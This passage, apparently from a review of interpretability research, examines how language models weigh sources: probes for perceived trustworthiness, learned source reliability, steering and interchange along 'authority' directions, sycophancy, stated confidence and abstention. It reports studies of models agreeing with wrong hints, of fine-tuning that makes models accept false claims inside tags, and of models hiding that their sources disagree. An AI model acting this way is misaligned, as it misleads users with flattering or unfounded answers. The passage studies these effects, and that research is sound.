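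When most of the other sources agreed with the analyst, the presentation hardly affected the answer. Pradhan and Goley describe consensus as a gate that controls how much the analyst's wording matters. That may be right, but some of this effect is unavoidable. If two colleagues report figures close to the analyst's, the model would give a similar answer even if it ignored the analyst, so noise in the analyst's message can change the answer less. Pradhan and Goley warn against comparing SPIs across levels of consensus for a similar reason.

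The tracing shows that the analyst's words matter, but not that the model uses the direction found by the methodology probe, because the noise destroys everything the words convey. Testing that would require changing the activation only along this direction. All of these analyses concern the model before it reasons. After reasoning, the methodology probe's AUROC was about 0.2 lower in both models (0.64 for Qwen and 0.71 for OLMo), so the later steps may work differently. The behaviour was similar with reasoning switched off.

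### A judgement of quality or of style

A model that distinguishes sound from unsuitable methods in three domains could be judging the quality of the work or recognising a style. Pradhan and Goley checked several simple cues. The descriptions of unsuitable methods shared at most 17% of their words between domains. These descriptions were also shorter than those of sound methods, but the OLMo probe still transferred with an AUROC of 0.79 after the direction associated with length was removed. Jargon cannot explain the result, because the sound method contains less of it in two domains and more in the third. A classifier using only jargon density had an average AUROC of 0.33 on new domains.

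None of these controls accounts for differences in concrete detail. The sound descriptions give the source and amount of data, for example 14 regions, 48,000 users and a six-week test. The unsuitable ones mostly name techniques and give one sample size. A probe that detected only whether a description gives details of its data would transfer between domains and favour the better analyst in every case, even if the model did not represent which method fits which question.

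Swapping the questions would settle this, in the same way that swapping roles controls for words:

| Method | "What share of voters supports the tax?" | "Did the tax reduce smoking?" |
|---|---|---|
| A survey of 2,000 randomly chosen voters | Suitable | Unsuitable |
| Smoking rates in 40 towns with and without the tax, before and after it began | Unsuitable | Suitable |

Each description and each question appears once in a suitable pair and once in an unsuitable one, so neither style nor detail can predict the label. If the methodology probe still worked on these pairs, it would be detecting something much closer to quality. Pradhan and Goley call the signal "methodology-appropriateness" rather than "validity", but they also describe it as a response to the register of analytical text, which fits the evidence better.

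Training seems to strengthen this response without teaching the model to check the numbers. Pradhan and Goley tested OLMo 3 after successive stages of training. The difference in SPI between sound and unsuitable methods rose from 0.44 after the first stage to 0.61 after the last, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06.

### Probes for perceived trustworthiness

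Readers also get an impression of how trustworthy a writer is from how the writer tells a story. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, looked for this impression in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,400 personal accounts of buying something, which readers had rated for trustworthiness on a five-point scale. Ratings of 3 or more counted as high trust, so the high group includes accounts that readers found neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

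They trained a probe on each attention head's output at the last token. The best probe was 66.5% accurate in Llama 3.1 8B, 61.8% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 66.9% in Mistral 7B. These results are clearly weaker than the methodology probe's AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.92, although accuracy and AUROC aren't directly comparable.

They may be weaker still, because picking the best of many heads can inflate the result, just as picking the best layer can. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and the test set, a fifth of the data, has only 280 accounts. If 1,024 independent probes guessed at random on balanced classes, the best would score about 60%. So 61.8% is hard to distinguish from chance unless the head was chosen on a separate validation set.

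Yeo and colleagues note that qualities psychologists link to trust, such as fairness and certainty, were also among the easiest to read. Joy was too. The probes may therefore be detecting the general tone of a review rather than trustworthiness, since a cheerful account of a good purchase may score high on all of these. A lexical baseline, a comparison within positive reviews, and a test on a different kind of text would help distinguish the two. Such checks can substantially change the interpretation. In the study of medical evidence grades, for example, word features alone did better than any probe.

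Natural accounts have an advantage over the chats because they vary in hundreds of ways, so a probe cannot succeed by telling two fixed messages apart. Accuracy is low partly because of this variety and partly because the labels depend on readers, who often disagree about whom to trust.

### How models may learn which sources to rely on

In all of these experiments, the model already has its preferences before it sees the prompt. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, show one way training could produce such preferences. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on short definitions that link a made-up alias to a famous person. Each definition starts with a tag that stands in for a source. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is the alias. The tags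 are random strings, so the model cannot have learned to trust some more than others before fine-tuning.

The training has two stages:

1. The model sees definitions with two tags, along with questions and answers about the aliases. With the reliable tag, the answers fit the person in the definition (asked what xyz did, the answer is "Queen"). With the unreliable tag, they never do.
2. The model sees definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, and no questions.

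When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers matched the definition more often if the definition had the reliable tag. The second stage doesn't reward this, because it contains no questions to answer. The model also learned to predict the definitions themselves equally well with either tag. The first stage must therefore have changed how much the model takes from a definition, which is why the researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

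The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in a small model trained from scratch and in an image classifier, so it does not depend on what a language model already knows about sources. In most tests, the effect occurred only when the word order put the person's name last.

In another version, the tag was right only most of the time. When it was right for 95% of the aliases, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag. The questions and answers in the training data contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones, so here the source influenced the model more than the available evidence about the claim did.

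When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. It may therefore have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one. The researchers say they cannot explain this result, and when they combined the two stages, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

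They offer two possible mechanisms. The first concerns gradients, the lists of numbers that specify how training changes each weight. If training takes a small step of size η on a definition, the error on a related question changes by approximately

Δ(question error) ≈ −η × (definition gradient · question gradient)

If the gradients for a definition and its question are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and η = 0.1, learning the definition reduces the error on the question by 0.06. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the error stays the same, so learning the definition does not help with the question. After the first stage, the gradients of new definitions were better aligned with those of their questions when the definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable tag. The cause of this alignment is unclear.

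The second possibility is that the model stores both kinds of definitions and learns to retrieve only the reliable ones. If so, its activations on a question about xyz might reveal which tag the definition of xyz had. A linear probe could identify the tag when the alias came first in the definition, but not when the tag came first, which was the standard format. Trust in a source can therefore affect what a model learns without leaving a trace that a simple probe can find, so a researcher who tested only the activations could wrongly conclude that the source made no difference.

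*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the result as a form of inference to the best explanation, in which the model treats a source's reliability as a hypothesis that explains why the source's statements agree with other training data. This interpretation describes the model's overall behavior and is compatible with either mechanism.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) later gave tags a similar role inside the prompt. It describes models trained to accept whatever appears between two "facts" tags. A readout of how strongly the trained models' activations marked a statement as false was 0.31 to 0.34 for false statements without the tags and 0.00 to 0.01 for those inside them. The readout was fitted to the original model, so training might have made it less accurate. But it still responded to the same statements without the tags, which suggests that the tags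 changed how the models treated the claims. When users pushed back, the trained models held on to the false fact in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. They gave it up in the rest, so a readout near zero does not mean that a model holds a claim firmly.

Ordinary training data contain natural versions of such tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia article, which is more useful for predicting other text than a post on the forum 4chan. The same process could explain the preference for government agencies and newspapers, if their statements agree with other documents more often than those of anonymous accounts. Pradhan and Goley explain their results in a related way. Careful analytical language usually accompanies good work, so it is a useful cue, but published statistics are almost always possible, so a model has little chance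 to learn what an impossible one implies. Both explanations are plausible but untested on real training data. One test would be to fine-tune a model on reports in which impossible statistics reliably accompany wrong conclusions, then check whether it discounts a kind of impossible statistic that it wasn't trained on.

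## Testing whether the answer depends on the representation

Steering and interchange alter an activation along only one direction, unlike causal tracing. Both can show that the direction affects the answer, but only interchange tests whether the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes.

### Two interventions and their controls

Steering adds a direction v to an activation h while the model runs:

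h′ = h + αv

The researcher chooses the strength α. If the answer changes, something in the later layers responds to a push along v. Interchange uses two matched prompts, such as one with a trustworthy source (H, for high trust) and one with a dubious source (L), and gives one the value that the other naturally has. For a direction s of length 1, that value is z = s·h, and the edit to the low-trust prompt is

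h′(L) = h(L) + (z(H) − z(L)) × s

The rest of the activation stays the same.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and s = (1, 0). The dubious source gives (1, 5) and the trustworthy one gives (3, 6). They differ by 2 along s, so v = (2, 0). Steering with α = 4 changes (1, 5) to (9, 5), while interchange changes it to (3, 5). Suppose also that the first number stays between 0 and 4 on every ordinary prompt, and that later layers change the answer only when that number exceeds 6. Steering then changes the answer and interchange does not, which shows that the direction can control the answer even though the unedited model never uses it to do so.

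The usual control is a random direction. In steering, it shows whether any push of the same length would disrupt the answer. In interchange, it is a weak control, because in a space of 4,000 dimensions the difference between two activations typically has only about 1.6% of its length along a random direction, so the swap changes almost nothing. Variance-matched controls are stricter because they use directions along which activations differ more. A shuffled-label control repeats the whole fitting procedure with the labels "high" and "low" assigned at random, to show how much the procedure achieves without any information about trust.

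The best direction for reading a stance may not be the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions of the form

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the two classes, and Σ describes how much activations vary within a class. A large λ gives the direction of the difference of means, and a small one gives less weight to noisy coordinates. If the means differ by (1, 1) and the variances are 1 and 100, λ = 0 gives the direction (1, 0.01). This works well as a probe because it mostly ignores the noisy second coordinate. But steering along it hardly changes that coordinate, and later layers may respond to both coordinates.

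Sadeghi and Becker found that, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best steering direction was always closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally, so no direction could do better just because it was applied more strongly.

Where the activations come from also matters. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards behaviours such as mentioning dogs, writing with emojis or refusing. Steering succeeded 47.6% of the time on average when the direction came from the last token of a prompt asking for the behaviour, and 19.8% when it was averaged over answers that already showed the behaviour. If the same holds for doubt, a researcher should take the direction from activations just before the model expresses doubt, rather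 than from text that already expresses it.

### Steering with the authority of a claim

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) found a one-dimensional "knob", a direction that controls whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. A typical prompt contained the claim that the capital of France is London, followed by an instruction either to use this context or to answer from memory. Because the instruction specified which to use, the model did not have to judge how far to trust the claim.

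In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) removed the instruction and changed only how the prompt presents a false claim. The high-authority version says "The grass is definitely purple." The low-authority version says "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." The model then chooses the colour of the grass from twelve colours, which shows whether it followed the context ("purple") or its memory ("green").

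The authority direction was fitted on prompts whose claims are true, so context and memory agree. The model should answer "green" whether the text presents that answer as definite or as a rumour, so the direction cannot simply encode a difference between two answers. At each layer, the direction is the difference between the mean activations at the last token, computed from 200 prompts of each kind.

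They then steered Qwen2.5-7B at layer 21 on the false claims. Adding the direction to low-authority prompts with α = 4 raised the share of answers that followed the context from 0.14 to 0.76. Subtracting it from high-authority prompts with α = 3 lowered the share from 0.90 to 0.06. A random vector of the same length had a much smaller effect. The colour in the context gained the most of the twelve in 76% of examples, compared with 8% by chance, so the direction does not just favour a particular colour.

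An α of 4 means four times the average natural difference between the two kinds of prompt. Even at that strength, steering reached only 0.76, while the high-authority wording alone reached 0.90. The direction at this one layer can strongly influence the answer, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the wording's natural effect passes through it.

Besides the direction for "definitely" and "unverified rumor", Shih and colleagues fitted directions to source credibility, cited evidence and consensus. In both Qwen and Llama, a direction fitted to any one of these four kinds of cue also worked on the other three. Changing first-person confidence from "I might be wrong" to "I am certain", however, shifted Qwen's answers by only about 0.01, and the direction fitted to this contrast had little effect on any prompts.

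This transfer suggests that the four cues affect something in common, which could be either trust in the source or a tendency to copy the answer from the context. Both are plausible because the activations come from the last token, where the model is about to answer. To tell them apart, a researcher could steer along the same direction while asking the model how reliable the source is. If the direction represents trust, the model's assessment of the source should change too.

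### How much of the natural effect the direction carries

Shih and colleagues then swapped natural values between matched high- and low-authority prompts. They did this at eight layers in the same run, because a swap at one layer had a smaller effect. They report the result as gap closure:

closure = [(p(L←H) − p(L)) + (p(H) − p(H←L))] / (p(H) − p(L))

Here p(L) and p(H) are the shares of answers that follow the context without an intervention. The arrow in p(L←H) means that low-authority prompts received the high-authority values, and p(H←L) is the reverse. Because the formula adds up two changes, closure can reach 2. The mediation index is half the closure, so its maximum is 1. Suppose that the shares are 0.10 and 0.90 before the swap:

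| Result of the swap | Low-authority prompts | High-authority prompts | Closure | Mediation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| About a third of the way | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| The two become equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Full exchange | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2 | 1 |

Closure was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Shih and colleagues describe these figures as the share of the authority effect that interchange reproduces. This makes the swap's effect sound twice as large as it is, because on average the swap moved each group of prompts only 34%, 28% and 15% of the way to the other. The results are still good evidence that the unedited models use these directions, because every swapped value came from an ordinary prompt. Most of the authority effect must pass through something else, such as other directions, token positions or layers.

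The evidence for a dedicated authority direction is much stronger in Qwen than in Llama or OLMo. Random swaps had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues also used two kinds of variance-matched control, both with the part along the authority direction removed. The first kind was the difference between two real activations. The second was a random mix of directions, weighted by how much activations vary along them. In Qwen, the mediation index was 0.35, compared with 0.049 for the best control of the first kind. These values give a ratio of about 7, although one table in the paper reports 18. Qwen's index was also seven times that of the best control of the second kind. For the first kind, the ratio was 2.9 in Llama and 2.2 in OLMo. For the second, it was only 1.2 in Llama, and OLMo's margin was marginal.

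Swapping more directions increased the effect but made it less specific. On 24 objects not used for fitting, swapping one direction per layer in Qwen gave an index of 0.33, two gave 0.69 and four gave 0.84. However, directions fitted to shuffled authority labels did at least as well as those fitted to the real labels in all 99 repeats with two directions per layer, and in 66 of 99 with four.

A likely reason is that the extra directions came from prompts with false claims. On those prompts, the model is often about to say "purple" in one version and "green" in the other, so a swap can carry over the answer itself. In the extreme case, swapping the last token's entire activation after the final layer would exchange the answers completely, whatever had made them differ. A large effect is therefore informative only if the swap is narrow enough to exclude the answer.

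### The same test on other tasks

If a model had one general direction for authority, a direction fitted on colours should also work on other facts. Shih and colleagues tested this with a second task, about what objects are made of. The natural gap between high and low authority on this task was 0.56. Directions fitted on the task itself closed 57% of the gap, while directions fitted on colours closed only 8.5% and the best of eight controls closed 4.3%. On the colour task, directions fitted on materials closed 21% of the gap, compared with 74% for directions fitted on colours. The 74% comes from a different run than the 68% above. So the directions carry over between the tasks, but only a little.

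The values transferred better than the directions. When the researchers kept the material directions and inserted values measured on colour prompts, they closed 68% of the gap on materials. A version that mixed up high and low authority closed 8%. The researchers see this as evidence that authority values can influence answers across tasks.

It would be a misreading, though, to treat those values as rich information about authority.

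Replacing each prompt's own value with a single average for high or low authority worked about equally well (70% with colour averages, 77% with material averages). The value transferred between tasks therefore carries little more than "high" or "low" on a similar numerical scale, and the direction still has to come from the receiving task.

The third test, which used facts about states and countries, gives the clearest example of a direction that distinguishes authority but has little effect on the answer. A direction fitted on one kind of fact distinguished high from low authority on the other with an AUROC between 0.995 and 1.000. Authority also affected the answers, with natural gaps of 0.454 for countries and 0.492 for states. But swapping values along the direction fitted on the other kind of fact had almost no effect, at most 0.014 for countries and 0.038 for states at any of the 28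 layers.

These swaps changed one layer at a time, whereas the colour and material experiments changed eight. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that repeated swaps might have worked here too. The authority effect also shrank when they added redundant statements to the prompts, such as ones that identify each entity with itself. The natural gaps fell to 0.120 and 0.065, although authority remained just as readable. An AUROC of 1 was therefore a poor guide to how much authority would influence the answer.

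### Choosing between two documents

In the authority study, the context competed with the model's memory. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave two small models a question and two documents with incompatible answers. For example, one document says that Ireland gained independence in 1922 and the other says 1985. They fitted a direction to the difference between answers based on the second document and answers based on the first, then steered Qwen 0.8B along it on 100 questions, with the documents in both orders:

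| Steering | Answers from the second document |
|---|---|
| Towards the first document | 32.2% |
| None | 51.5% |
| Towards the second document | 74.7% |

A random direction left the rate between 51.0% and 52.3%. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B. Steering changed the source in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction, but 27 of the 28 changes went the intended way.

This direction tracks which document the model follows, and neither document had a better reputation. It was easiest to read while the model was producing its answer and much weaker at the end of the prompt, so it may partly record a choice the model has already made. To connect it with trust, a researcher could label one document as coming from a hoax website and test whether interchange along this direction accounts for the resulting shift in which document the model follows.

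Choosing which document to follow and telling the user about the conflict seem to involve different signals. Even when prompted to describe any disagreement, Qwen mentioned it in only 35.3% of answers. The signal for disclosure was clearest at layer 17, before the answer began, while the signal for source choice was clearest at layer 13, during the answer. On 109 questions where the model had not mentioned the conflict, steering with two directions made it do so in 46. A retrieval system could therefore represent that its sources disagree and still present one source's claim as settled.

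### Authority and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three models medical questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, attributed to people with different levels of expertise. The models followed the hints more often when the supposed expertise was higher, though no prompt told them to rank the sources. The researchers trace the effect to a late layer, where the correct answer becomes hard to read from the activations, increasingly so as the source's authority rises. An intervention with mean vectors did not reverse this loss, and step-by-step reasoning reversed it only partly.

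Joswin and colleagues call this "knowledge erasure", a stronger claim than these results support. Late layers prepare the next word, so we would expect the correct answer to fade there once the model is about to give the hinted one. The fading could be a consequence of the changed answer instead of its cause. A failed probe also doesn't show that the information is gone, as the game with allies and rivals demonstrated. Since reasoning recovers some of the correct answers, the model must still have access to the relevant knowledge.

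*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), by contrast, found that models agreed with users' incorrect opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed, and that the models did not represent this expertise internally. It too found that the effect arises in later layers, and supported this by copying activations between runs. Opinions in the first person ("I believe…") produced more sycophancy than those in the third person ("They believe…").

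The two studies may be compatible. Joswin and colleagues attributed hints to other people, while the 2025 study varied what users claimed about themselves. A model could give weight to a described expert but little weight to a user's own credentials. The weak effect of "I am certain" in the authority study would fit this. But the studies also used different models and questions, so a direct comparison is still needed.

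### Steering stated confidence

A model's stated confidence is easy to steer. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked models how confident they were that they would answer a question correctly, using eleven prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for stated confidence below 25% from the average for stated confidence above 75%. They averaged these differences over questions and scaled the result to the typical length of an activation.

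The table shows the average stated confidence under steering. The last three columns use a direction fitted only on mathematical problems:

| Model | Maths, α = −0.75 | Maths, α = 0 | Maths, α = 0.75 | Trivia, α = −0.75 | Trivia, α = 0 | Trivia, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% | 10.8% | 41.0% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% | 6.0% | 24.2% | 76.5% |
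| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% | 52.7% | 59.2% | 64.3% |

The direction clearly controls how much confidence these models express, although it transferred much less well in Qwen. It does not necessarily change how likely the model is to be right, or any internal estimate of that likelihood. The direction was derived from prompts with instructions about how confident to be, so steering may reproduce the effect of such an instruction.

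Miao and Ungar also trained a probe to predict how often the model answers each question correctly. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the one for stated confidence (cosine below 0.04), and they conclude that models represent the two separately. But as with the truth probes, noise in the probes' trained weights pushes such cosines towards zero. When they compared differences of means instead, the cosine reached 0.26, which is considerable for such a large space. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response. So the relationship between the two signals depends on the method and the prompt.

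The separation is still useful. Miao and Ungar used the first probe to estimate the model's accuracy, then steered its stated confidence to match. They report that this improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

### Adding and removing doubt

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and often interrupt it with sentences such as "Wait, let me double-check that." Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered this kind of doubt in Qwen3-1.7B using a natural language autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds it from the description. Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt, and edited the descriptions so that they predicted an ordinary next step. The average change in the rebuilt activations gave a "continue" direction.

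Adding this direction at paragraph breaks removed about 90% of the paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt. On a full test of school-level mathematics, it shortened the output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Accuracy fell more on harder problems, by up to 7 points on competition questions.

To add doubt, Vitenko tried two approaches. One reversed the continue direction. The other built a new direction from the same 35 points by editing the descriptions to predict "Wait, let me double-check that." The unsteered model wrote 27 to 29 doubtful paragraphs per solution, and steering changed that number as follows:

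| Strength | Continue direction, reversed | Doubt direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +24.5 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | +50.9 | +1.3 |
| 1 | +194.6 | −1.1 |

The direction built from an explicit description of doubt had no detectable effect on doubt, so its label did not predict what it would do. This may be because the model was already about to express doubt at all 35 points, leaving the edit little to change. A single doubt edit at an ordinary paragraph break did raise the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt, from 8.8% to 35.1%. The "more doubt" and "continue" directions were also nearly perpendicular, so one was not simply the opposite of the other.

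Vitenko identified doubt by looking for English words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "But". This method can miss a check that uses none of these words, and it can include a "Wait" that isn't followed by a check. At the lowest strength, reversing the direction nearly doubled the number of paragraphs counted as doubtful without clearly changing accuracy, so we can't tell whether the model had become less sure or was only writing "Wait" more often.

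A readable signal can also fail as a guide for intervention. Vitenko used a probe that predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether the model was about to make a check that would correct a wrong answer. Switching off steering before the predicted checks preserved no more accuracy than switching it off equally often at random, and saved fewer tokens.

### Detecting unanswerable questions and declining to answer

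Clinical models' activations carried some information about evidence grades that their stated answers lacked, and a similar gap appears with unanswerable questions. In a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,369 questions, a linear probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes), but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

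The model also declined 27.4% of the answerable questions, so its abstentions did not follow answerability, and we can't conclude that it represents that it should abstain but fails to do so. The answerable questions were mostly trivia, which a small model may not have learned, while many of the unanswerable ones were subjective or hypothetical questions that a model can reasonably discuss. This difference in style may also have made the two groups easy for the probe to separate. The test also scored each question along a separate direction, the difference of means between answerable and unanswerable questions. Among the unanswerable questions, those the model answered scored as slightly more unanswerable than those it declined, which is the opposite of what we would expect if this direction drove abstention.

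Matched questions reduce the problem of style. For *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) made pairs of videos that differ by one change, such as a wall that hides a collision, which makes the outcome impossible to determine. In Qwen3-VL-8B, probes trained on one kind of scene and tested on another reached an AUROC of up to 0.91. Yet when the prompt did not mention abstaining, the model abstained on only 18.7% of the videos in which something blocked the view, and on 9.3% of those that stopped before a chaotic motion had settled. Steering at a single layer could induce or suppress abstention, which adds some causal evidence to the probe results.

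The results for mathematical problems differ between models. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained one probe to detect whether a problem is solvable and another to detect whether the model treats it as solvable. Steering Qwen3-4B along the probes' directions made it abstain more often on unsolvable problems, but strong steering also made it give up on 60% to 80% of the solvable ones, compared with the normal 1%. Restricting the steering to tokens where the first probe detected an unsolvable problem prevented most of this damage. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 31B, the same method shifted the activations as intended but had no measurable effect on abstention.

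Despite this null result, steering can change how often Llama abstains. Sadeghi and Becker steered the same Llama model, along with a Qwen and a Gemma model, towards "unknown" on trivia questions, and abstention rose in all three. They used the difference of means, whereas Xiros and colleagues used the weights of trained probes, which may be less effective for steering. The tasks also differed, so testing this explanation would require trying both kinds of direction on the same problems.

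Sadeghi and Becker also grouped wrong answers by how consistently the model gave them. Steering raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points when the model repeated the same wrong answer in at most two of five further attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points when it repeated the answer in at least four. Steering may bring out existing uncertainty more easily than it creates new doubt. A simpler possibility is that a consistent answer is initially more probable relative to "I don't know", so the same amount of steering is less likely to make the model abstain.
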